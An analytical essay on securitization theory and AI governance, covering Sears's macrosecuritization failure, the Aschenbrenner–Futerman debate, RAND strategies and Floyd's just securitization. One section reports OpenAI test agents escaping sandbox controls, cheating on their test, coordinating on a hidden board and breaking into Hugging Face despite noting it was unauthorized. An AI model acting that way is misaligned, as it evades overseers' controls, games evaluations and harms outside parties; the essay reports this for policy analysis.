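*Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), a University of Toronto dissertation by the political scientist Nathan Sears, examines what happens to these appeals. Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way to survive it, but states do too little to make humanity safe.

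Sears explained the failures as a contest between two stories. In the story about humanity, the danger itself is the enemy, so states should restrain themselves together. In the national story, the enemy is a rival state, so each country needs the dangerous technology before its rival gets it. If the great powers agree on the story about humanity, they may act on it. If they adopt the national story, they fear each other more than they fear the danger. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much influence each story's supporters had at home, and what leaders believed.

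His clearest example is the effort to control atomic energy. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear work and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Both governments could say they favored protecting humanity, but neither would accept the other's order.

Sears looked at ten attempts in all. He studied atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI in detail.

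| Danger or proposal | Outcome in Sears's account | A complication |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | The United States already had the bomb |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partial success | The treaty let five states keep theirs |
| Biological weapons | At least partial success | The Soviet Union cheated |
| Ozone hole | At least partial success | Industry could find substitutes |
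| Nuclear winter | At least partial success | Its effect is hard to separate from the end of the Cold War |
| Global warming | Failure | There is no quick remedy |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban |
| AI, from 2014 | Failure | The outcome is still open |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Largely the same danger as global warming |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | It has many separate causes |

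### What ten cases can prove

Four of the ten cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so Sears had six dangers to compare. Scholars also disagree about the verdicts. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2023) questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. He also thinks Sears left out a good example of cooperation, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are much stricter and hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded.

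The theory is also somewhat circular. Sears defines failure as too weak a response by states, then explains it by a lack of agreement among the states whose response matters most. The claim that national security language prevents this agreement is more informative. But rivalry could produce both the language and the failure, in which case changing the language would do little good.

Rivalry alone can't explain this, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear proliferation and ban biological weapons during the Cold War. A simpler explanation is that states give up what they don't much want. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, and biological weapons added little to its power. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer weren't a source of military power either.

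Both accounts imply that AI will be hard to control because governments expect a lot from it, but they lead to different advice. If Sears is right, scientists and officials can improve the odds of control by describing the danger differently. If states keep whatever is valuable to them, control depends on making an AI race less valuable or an agreement easier to check. The ten cases can't show which account is correct, but they support Sears's more modest point that great powers have sometimes cooperated against a common danger while remaining enemies.

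### Aschenbrenner's argument for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues for putting the nation first about as strongly as anyone has. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over a country with nuclear weapons. He fears above all that China or another adversary will steal an AI system that can do AI research just before progress becomes explosive. "The United States must win," he writes, and he expects the government to take charge of developing superintelligence.

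Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would make AI development safer. He thinks researchers can probably work out how to make superintelligence do what people intend, but that they will need time at the critical moment. A country only two months ahead of its rival would risk losing its lead if it stopped, while a country ahead by a year or two could spend an extra six months on safety. He considers a treaty too fragile because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it.

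He also presents victory as good for people outside the United States, and protecting the country as a way to protect everyone. He says that he doesn't know which values are right and wants a free society because it leaves people room to disagree about them.

Gideon Futerman, a researcher interested in extreme risks, replied soon afterwards that Aschenbrenner was telling the same story that Sears had found so damaging. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity." Three of the seven uses of "existential" describe a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner treats China as the enemy, a role that people who speak for humanity usually give to superintelligence.

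Counting words is weak evidence of what an author cares about. Futerman's answer is that good motives don't matter much here, because a program to win for humanity's sake would look like any other national program. He also makes stronger points that don't depend on the count:

- **The reasoning is circular.** Aschenbrenner rejects a pause because the United States has to win, and says it has to win because a pause is not the way.
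- **A lead may never feel large enough.** The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had fallen out of the race, and in the late 1950s Americans worried about a "missile gap" that was really in their favor. Officials who had treated AI as a matter of survival for years would have to relax just when victory seemed close.
- **The race could start a war.** If superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival that sees it coming has a reason to attack first.

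I find the point about the lead the most persuasive, since Aschenbrenner's whole argument for safety depends on somebody choosing to use up the lead on safety. Futerman also suggests that AGI might arrive much later without a huge government program. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because private companies have kept paying for larger systems without one.

### Incentives or stories

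Some readers objected that Futerman treats the choice between protecting the nation and protecting humanity as a choice of narrative, when incentives may determine which one governments choose. Appeals to humanity won't make a treaty safe if a country could gain permanent dominance by breaking it. Futerman conceded that he had missed a paragraph on international agreements when he accused Aschenbrenner of ignoring them, but he still thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed them with too little argument.

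Futerman added that an unstable treaty does not prove that racing is best. Governments could also regulate AI through ordinary politics, or treat it as a risk to manage, without first agreeing that humanity's survival is at stake. And states might see an advantage in a pact while nobody has superintelligence. In 1946 one side already had the bomb, which made an equal bargain much harder.

This dispute depends a great deal on how difficult safety is. Someone who thinks researchers can solve the main problems in months, as Aschenbrenner does, will value a one-year lead highly. If the work is expected to take decades, the lead has almost no value and there is more reason to want everyone to slow down. Futerman and Aschenbrenner could therefore agree about China and still disagree about what to do.

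The two camps can also use each other's evidence. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, an article on military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that people present these technologies either as catastrophic dangers or as indispensable to national survival. Both descriptions start from the claim that the technology is enormously powerful. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously because he feared a German bomb. By 1945 he was trying to stop the United States from using its own. A scientist who tells a senator that AI could kill everyone may likewise lead the senator to think that the United States should develop it first.

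### When one country's defenses protect others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells dispute Sears's claim that national and human security usually conflict. They argue that the effect depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it describes the threat and what it then does.

Suppose a government worries that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen. It could require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and tighten screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Officials might have only their own citizens in mind, but preventing the pathogen from being made would also protect people in other countries. Other governments would have similar reasons to act, since none of them wants private groups to acquire such power. Each government could begin separately and negotiate later about whatever it couldn't handle alone.

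The history of biological weapons partly supports this argument. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the United States ended its program to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and countries negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. However, although the American decision could reduce the number of weapons in the world, it couldn't make the Soviet Union end its own program, and the convention had no inspectors to catch the cheating.

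Their other example is the security of model weights. Washington could make AI companies guard these files more closely so that China can't copy them. That would also make the files harder for criminals and terrorists to steal, even if officials never had them in mind. Other countries would benefit from this, although it would also protect the American lead. However, Futerman has suggested that better security could make racing more attractive, because a country gains less by racing if a rival can quickly steal whatever it builds.

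Unlike a swarm of attack drones, software repairs can protect people in other countries as well as the one that makes them. When an American company uses AI to find and fix a flaw in a program that hospitals use everywhere, a hospital in Brazil becomes safer too, provided it gets the update.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that a government more interested in defeating a rival than in containing AI's dangers will probably militarize the technology and take more risks. In the worst case, one country might bomb another's data centers to stop it from getting too far ahead. Their argument therefore supports judging national measures one by one, and most of those that pass address a danger the rival shares.

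### How a danger becomes permanent

Even a government that understands the danger may no longer be able to give up the technology. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, uses the atomic bomb to explain how this happens.

The bomb would have been easiest to control when it was new, but people disagreed then about how dangerous it was. The scientists who wanted international control only half persuaded President Truman, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely understood, states had built armies and alliances around nuclear weapons, and people had built careers around them. Scholars of technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

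Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer, but a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. A hypothetical example shows why leaders might accept that risk. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, a president serving eight years would have a 92% chance of leaving office before it failed. Over a century, the chance of failure would be about 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to its successors. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems because it seems far off and they don't see what they could do about it.

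AI may or may not follow this pattern. If researchers could make superintelligence safe once and for all, the danger would end. If every new system could go wrong in a new way, the risk would return with each one, and a company or government could keep deciding that one more step was worth the risk. In Sears's theory, fear of a rival is mostly to blame. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a country could also keep a dangerous technology because its leaders will have left office before the harm occurs.

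### Who gets to speak for humanity

Sears wanted governments to adopt a policy aimed at humanity's survival, which he called "existential security." Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticized him for applying the language of national security on a planetary scale without examining the consequences enough.

Someone who declares an emergency on behalf of humanity claims special powers over everyone, not just over one nation. Hobson and Corry warn that powerful states could pass off their own interests as humanity's, and that the practical result might be "a global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. They point out that governments have used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to justify violence, often against people they excluded from both.

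They also worry about using emergency measures against risks, because risks never run out, so the emergency might never end. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis," in which he considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from developing a catastrophic technology.

The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy shows how the problem can arise without bad faith. Many of the Americans who wrote it sincerely wanted to save the world from nuclear war. Soviet leaders saw it as a scheme to stop their research while the United States kept its bombs for the time being. A worldwide freeze on advanced AI would have a similar effect, because it would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

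Belfield quotes Sears himself asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitting that his own work had covered over differences between communities. This doesn't make national programs safer, since they concentrate power too. But Americans can at least sue their government or vote it out, while it is unclear what people could do about an international AI authority that misused its powers.

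### What Beijing's security language does

Chinese leaders also speak of AI in terms of security, but to persuade different audiences. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government does this to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Local governments do most of China's public spending, and private companies employ many of its best engineers, so even under an authoritarian government, a plan from Beijing achieves little without their effort.

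Zeng traces the language to long-standing fears of falling behind in technology, the Communist Party's concern for its own rule, and tension with other great powers. The referent object is therefore partly the regime, and the American texts have no real equivalent. Chinese officials can treat a chatbot that criticizes the party as a security problem even if it threatens nobody's life.

Zeng also warns that treating AI mainly as a matter of security could harm China's own aims. Officials may turn inward and cut researchers off from foreign ideas and partners, which would hurt the Chinese AI industry's chances of leading the world. He was writing before the American chip controls of October 2022. Chinese officials who argue for self-reliance can now cite those controls, where they once relied on long-standing fears.

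### One vocabulary, three sets of rules

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They wanted to know why governments that all talk about safety and risk end up with such different rules.

They had a computer move a window of 15 words through the texts and record which terms appeared together. This gave them a network of linked terms for each government. They then looked at which terms had the most links, and which were linked to other well-connected terms. To see what "safety" meant in each place, they used a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

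$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\ln\left(\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right)}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of windows that contain the term $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. The result is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan* (0.286) |
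| Term with the best-connected links | "Conformity assessment" (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generated content" (0.484) |
| Term closest to "safety" | "Health" (0.517) | "Robustness" (0.383) | "Stability" (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as part of the infrastructure of a stable society. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," so Chinese texts often don't distinguish a faulty model from a threat to public order. Guo and Zhang call the result "structural incommensurability," meaning that the three governments use the same words for different things.

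The counts overstate the evidence because a word that appears once is counted in 15 overlapping windows. "Robustness" has a count of exactly 15 in the American texts, so the finding that Americans understand safety as robustness seems to depend on a single mention. The European result has much more support, though part of it may come from the stock phrase "health and safety." The Chinese result appears to rest on about nine mentions of "stability."

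The American terms also fit President Biden's 2023 order, one of the texts studied, much better than they fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Words such as "privacy," "employment" and "education" rank high, and no rival country appears among the leading terms. The study is out of date as a description of American policy in late 2026.

Guo and Zhang go too far when they say that the three governments aren't competing over a single thing. American and Chinese companies want the same chips, and export licenses specify which chips they cover. Their finding matters more for negotiators. If the United States and China both promised "safe AI," an American agency might test whether a model works reliably, while a Chinese agency might check its answers about politics. Each government could keep its promise and still suspect the other of cheating.

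### How Fudan read the June memorandum

Less than three weeks after Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered faster military and intelligence use of AI, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of it, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). They described a US government that still wanted few rules for AI companies but was tightening its control wherever national security was involved.

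They paid particular attention to who would get access to the best models. They expected that giving trusted partners early access under Trump's June 2 order would create an inner circle of companies and allies that accept American security requirements, and leave everyone else with fewer opportunities. They thought advanced AI might come to spread along the lines of rival blocs.

A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could not provide Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to foreign users, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic switched off access worldwide while it discussed how to restore it. Fudan University called this an escalation of a "securitization trend." American officials worried that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence users might get the models. A Chinese company could conclude from the same episode that it should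 never depend on an American company.

The Fudan researchers also predicted that faster military use of AI in one country would put pressure on others to catch up. They noted that, unlike nuclear powers, countries with military AI have no well-developed channels for explaining an accident or calming a crisis. The warning is sensible, but an American official could quote it as evidence that China will accelerate, just as a Chinese general could quote the memorandum to justify that acceleration.

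The analysis ends by calling for inclusive, multilateral governance and wider access to the technology, especially for poorer countries. Many people outside China want this too, but it would also help Chinese companies that the American restrictions keep out, and the paper contains little about China's own military AI. Hobson and Corry's warning therefore applies to Beijing as well as Washington. Such a proposal can still be good for other countries, but a rival will probably notice the self-interest first.

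### Two attempts to have both

In September 2026, RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, proposed a strategy that tries to protect both the nation and humanity. Its purpose, as quoted in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, is to secure "U.S. geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival with agency" (Clark, 2026). RAND calls the strategy "freedom of action" and argues that, since nobody knows how AI will develop, the government should spend money now so that it can choose later.

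The United States could lead AI development and suppress its competitors, or it could build safe superintelligence jointly with China, with shared computing power and inspections. It could also seek a worldwide halt. Under another option, called deterrence, it would stop its own most advanced work and prevent other countries from continuing theirs, destroying their programs if necessary. A policy of restraint, which people might justify in humanity's name, could therefore lead to an attack on another country.

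RAND makes the choice depend on five uncertainties:

1. How soon AI becomes too dangerous for its benefits to be worth it.
2. Whether people and advanced AI can live together stably.
3. Whether countries can agree to hold back.
4. Whether one country can gain a decisive lead.
5. Whether technology controls can stop a rival's program.

Some preparations would be useful whatever the answers are. Tools that show how much computing power a country is using could help inspectors check a treaty or help generals choose targets. But pursuing one option can make another harder. If the United States spends three years trying to suppress Chinese AI, Beijing is unlikely to then trust it as a partner in a joint laboratory.

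The stated purpose also leaves unclear which aim comes first when they conflict. Cibralic (2026), another RAND author, does rank them in *The Strategist's Dilemma*. She argues that leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty not to expose anyone, anywhere, to grave harm. She thinks the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may favor their own country only within that limit. The principle is clear, but a president would still have to decide what chance of catastrophe is low enough to accept.

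*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI rather than on winning the race or slowing it. It would do this partly by making its AI systems and suppliers more resilient. Clark thinks current American policy is closer to pure acceleration, like improving a car's engine without fitting brakes or seatbelts. He helps run a company that would have to follow any new rules, but he is asking for more caution than the government is.

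Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, put humanity first in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026. He asked countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He presented the technology itself as the threat and described a point of no return, so his call closely follows the grammar of macrosecuritization.

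The measures Burnham proposes are much less dramatic. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, all of which belong to risk framing. The state also remains central, since he plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek the agreement.

Sears counted only states able to destroy humanity as great powers, and named the United States, Russia and China. All three belong to the G20, so Burnham will have the right audience there. He may find the US government hard to persuade, since Trump's science adviser had already argued at the UN against new international governance structures.

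## Whether AI should be treated as a security emergency, and where the theory falls short

Burnham could be right about AI even if he persuades nobody. A critic of securitization theory might therefore say that people who study his wording should instead be checking whether the danger is real. This objection is realist in the everyday sense that some dangers exist before anyone names them, and two events in 2026 have strengthened it.

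### What AI models did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how copies of the models, working as agents, bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent noted that this was "arguably unauthorized," but the attack continued.

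No person told the agents to attack anyone. The agents were trying to get answers to their test, mostly to problems that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of them had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly assumed the test would also check how they had found it. The attack therefore did not improve their scores. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot."

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newest American standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses.

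US agencies had warned about the discoveries three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The NSA worries that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The mixed signals confused people. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

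### What a real danger leaves open

Neither event shows whom a government should protect or how. An American company's own models carried out the break-in, so there was no foreign enemy. A bigger lead over China would not have prevented it, and rushing to extend that lead could make another break-in more likely.

People who agreed on the facts also wanted different responses. OpenAI promised stricter isolation and more monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for openness, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators allowed to rerun the models, read complete records and interview staff. OpenAI had let METR and another group examine records from only one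 week in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the first message on the agents' board dated from May. If this had happened inside a secret national program, officials could have classified all of it.

The cryptographic weaknesses are closer to a conventional security threat because a hostile government could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. This is at least as good a reason to replace the old cryptography quickly as it is to speed up AI development, which a believer in the superiority rationale might favor. The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and are withholding their methods. This is probably wise, but it means a hospital or small bank knows it should hurry without knowing exactly which of its systems are weak.

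In the symposium that opens with Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, the criminologist Ian Loader accepts that threats can be real, but he thinks the important question is how people interpret and respond to them. He also criticizes researchers who imply that a government has overreacted without showing how large the danger was, and realists are right to make the same criticism.

### Taking AI off the security agenda

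Wæver generally prefers desecuritization. Floyd quotes his list of the "inevitable negative effects" of any securitization: a logic of necessity, fewer choices, and more power for a smaller elite. He thinks emergency treatment has these effects even when the threat is real.

For AI, desecuritization might mean that a civilian agency tests models and publishes its methods, or that Washington and Beijing bargain over chips as they do over other goods. Lene Hansen, Nissenbaum's co-author on the cyber security study, has described one form of desecuritization as a move out of the distinction between friend and enemy. Détente between the United States and the Soviet Union took years to achieve even part of that, and both countries kept their nuclear weapons throughout.

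Wæver's preference for taking issues off the security agenda has two weaknesses for AI. Better relations with China would make it easier to agree on safety rules, but they would not stop a badly trained model from breaking into another company. And an issue that leaves the security agenda doesn't necessarily enter democratic debate. Trump's postponement of the model review in May 2026 mainly preserved back-channel access, which does not fit what Wæver meant by "more politics."

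### Conditions for a justified emergency

Rita Floyd, a security studies scholar, thinks emergency treatment is sometimes right, for example against a highly lethal disease. Her *just securitization theory* adapts the just war tradition, which sets moral limits on starting, fighting and ending wars. The table applies her five conditions for starting emergency treatment to a secret American program to build AGI before China does.

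| Floyd's condition | Applied to a secret national AGI program |
|---|---|
| There is an objective threat to survival or essential character | The congressional commission that proposed such a program gave no evidence that China was close to AGI |
| The referent object deserves protection | The American people do, but a lead over other countries has no value of its own |
| The speaker sincerely means to protect it | Officials who mainly want a bigger budget fail |
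| The expected good exceeds the expected harm | Only protection from the named threat counts as good, so new medicines don't help the case |
| It has better prospects than less harmful options | Officials must compare it with regulation, a treaty and tighter security at existing labs |

On the public evidence, the program fails the first condition and probably the last. A president might have secret intelligence that China is months from AGI, which could change the answer. But the public couldn't judge that intelligence, and one of Floyd's aims is to help the public hold officials to account.

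Floyd also limits what officials may do once an emergency begins. Their measures must address only the threat that justified them, do as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights. Guarding a model's weights could pass this test. Keeping a model's newly discovered misbehavior secret would usually fail, because other developers need that information to protect people from the same fault.

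The rules for ending an emergency are even harder for such a program to meet. Officials must end emergency measures once the original threat and any related new ones are gone, and should ideally announce that they have done so. Under these rules, once Germany had failed to build a bomb, the Manhattan Project's leaders would have had to stop or show that Japan posed a related existential threat. A program meant to keep a country ahead of its rivals has no obvious end, and officials would find it hard to announce the end of a program they had never acknowledged.

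Meeting the conditions only makes emergency treatment permissible. In a later chapter, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that it becomes a duty only when officials have tried less harmful measures and those have failed. The United States has barely tried them for advanced AI, since the June review is voluntary and the September accord has no penalties. Floyd allows an exception when the evidence already shows that the alternatives won't work. Floyd's example is a government under missile attack, which doesn't have to try diplomacy first. People who expect superintelligence very soon will say that AI is such a case, but their argument depends on forecasts rather than an observed attack.

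Floyd expects few real emergencies to pass her test, and says that possibly none has. Other scholars doubt that her theory would restrain anyone. Loader thinks officials in a panic won't stop to consult a list of principles, and may deny that they are declaring an emergency at all. Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, finds Floyd's ideas original but thinks the analytical version of just war theory Floyd uses limits where they apply.

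Another critic, the lawyer Fiona de Londras, points out that many counterterrorism measures are harmful without being exceptional enough for just securitization theory to cover, and Floyd concedes this. This gap is serious for AI because most American measures so far, including the chip controls, rest on ordinary law. The theory is therefore much better suited to judging a secret AGI program than what the government is doing now.

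### Precaution through ordinary regulation

Paul Roe, another participant in the symposium, objects that security doesn't have to mean an emergency. During a wave of burglaries, the police can arrest the burglars, but residents can also fit alarms, and the city can open youth centers that help young people find jobs. Advocates of risk framing mostly want the equivalent of alarms for AI, such as mandatory tests and incident reports.

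Cryptography is a good example of how well civilian preparation can work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, began collecting designs for quantum-resistant cryptography in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. It was preparing for powerful quantum computers that nobody had built. When AI models found weaknesses in older cryptography, the replacements already existed.

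The same example supports the main objection, that ordinary regulation may be too slow. In June 2026 Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new standards, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Less than six months later, the NSA was telling operators to hurry, and Anthropic and OpenAI had brought their own transitions forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The new standards may not be permanent either, since Matishak and Martin report that separate research by Anthropic had lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of them.

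AI agents can also act faster than any regulator can write a rule. The intruders at Hugging Face went from finding exposed passwords to controlling parts of its systems in about two days.

A regulator can still act quickly if a legislature has already given it the power. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration used its ordinary authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second fatal crash. Many other countries had acted sooner, but nobody had to declare that the nation's survival was at stake. A similar AI regulator could order a company to stop running a model, and the company could challenge the order in court afterwards. The United States has no such regulator, so the objection about speed applies more to its current laws than to risk framing in general.

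Risk framing is therefore the best default, provided the rules include powers to stop something quickly. It would be a poor choice if a single mistake could cause irreversible harm without warning, because regulators usually learn from accidents.

### Giving security agencies a different task

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent AGI and put their effort into AI that people can control. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Aguirre regards any one or two of these as manageable. An AI that designs proteins better than any chemist but does nothing else would be a tool, while a system that also made its own plans across every field would not.

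He proposes that governments track the computing power used to train and run AI models and set hard limits on it. Only a few companies make the specialized chips, so inspectors would have relatively few places to check. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Those who built more limited systems would get legal protection. The most dangerous systems would also need safety guarantees before anyone could develop or release them.

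Aguirre wants security agencies to make AI tools secure and trustworthy, as a source of national power as well as defense. This is politically clever, because an agency that would fight a plan to take AI away from it might accept one that gives it a different job.

Aguirre describes the danger in the language of survival, warning that "the human era would be over," but most of the measures he proposes are ordinary regulation. The exception is the cap on computing power, which would have to hold in China too and would stop companies from doing something they already spend enormous sums on.

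The line between tools and AGI has become harder to draw since he wrote. In March 2025 he could say that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face divided up work and pursued their own plan for days. A demand for controllable AI also does not rule out a race, since Trump's June memorandum requires both controllable systems and a decisive advantage over adversaries.

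### People who reject both kinds of alarm

Some critics think warnings about China and warnings about human extinction do the same damage. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that both draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by algorithms. He adds that company leaders who warn of catastrophe make themselves look indispensable by presenting themselves as the only people responsible enough to build the technology. In his view, the race with China then makes national security "another trump card against democratic deliberation."

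Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and little about corporate power or the infrastructure AI depends on. They want researchers to focus on how institutions use AI now, since any future danger would have to grow out of that use. Their September 2024 search covered only two academic databases, so it missed the reports and preprints where much AI safety research appears.

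Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, applies the word "securitization" to hype about AGI, but he uses it to mean exaggerating a threat, a narrower meaning than the Copenhagen School's. He put the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero. That estimate looks much less plausible now that AI models have found weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed. He also worries that officers may trust an AI system too much, or that a government may start a war because it expects AI to win it quickly. These practical concerns don't depend on his forecast.

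These critics are right that present harms deserve attention, but alarm about the future may not take attention away from them. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants worry more about catastrophe without making them worry less about immediate harms. Legislators have limited time, so the two concerns could still compete for attention in Congress. The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to classify as either a present harm or a speculative one, because it harmed a company in 2026 and was caused by the loss of control over AI agents that critics had called speculative.

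### Problems with the theory itself

Securitization theory can become circular. If a researcher says Congress funded an AI program because it accepted the threat, but the funding is the only evidence of that acceptance, the explanation adds nothing. Researchers can avoid this by looking for separate evidence of belief, such as private letters or votes on related bills, and by deciding in advance what would count as success. By that standard, the commission's 2024 request has failed so far, since Congress has ordered a Pentagon steering committee rather than a Manhattan Project. The problem is manageable for programs that need legislation but much worse when a president decides alone, as the competing explanations of Trump's decision in May show.

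The theory's Western bias matters mainly when comparing countries. Claire Wilkinson, who studied Kyrgyzstan's 2005 revolution, argued that the theory takes European ideas of the state and society for granted and overlooks people who act through protest rather than official speech. Juha Vuori answered part of this criticism in 2008 by adapting the theory to China, where leaders can't order everyone to believe them and use security language for several purposes, including justifying what they have already done. A researcher can therefore apply the theory to China's AI plans, but should not assume that secrecy and censorship there are departures from normal politics.

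In an article published online in 2019, Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit made the harsher charge that the theory is racist, partly because it contrasts securitization with "normal politics," which they said it idealized as civilized and European. Wæver and Buzan replied in 2020 that the article misrepresented their texts and accused it of a "deepfake methodology." The dispute over Wæver and Buzan's intentions has little bearing on a study of the Pentagon's budget, but the criticism of "normal politics" is more relevant, because moving AI from the military to the police would not feel like a return to normal for people the police already watch closely.

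The theory's reliance on speech is a more serious weakness. Researchers of the Paris School have long said that security measures can grow out of routine work, and the cryptographic discoveries show how much can happen before anyone speaks publicly. The companies told the government first, and when officials did speak publicly, they were partly trying to calm people. No one had publicly declared an emergency, although a small group had already been handling the matter in secret.

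The Copenhagen School's idea of institutionalized securitization explains why the NSA didn't need to make a speech, but it doesn't help an outsider find a secret program. Silence is sometimes a clue, as in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI companies already keep their best methods to themselves, so a similar silence today would be much harder to notice.

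Lene Hansen pointed out in 2000 that some people can't declare their own insecurity because speaking would put them in more danger. Her example was women in Pakistan at risk of honor killings, who could face punishment or further violence for reporting what had happened to them. Securitization theory starts from public claims, so it tends to miss these people. The equivalent in a secret AGI program might be a foreign-born researcher who notices a dangerous fault but could lose a visa by complaining.
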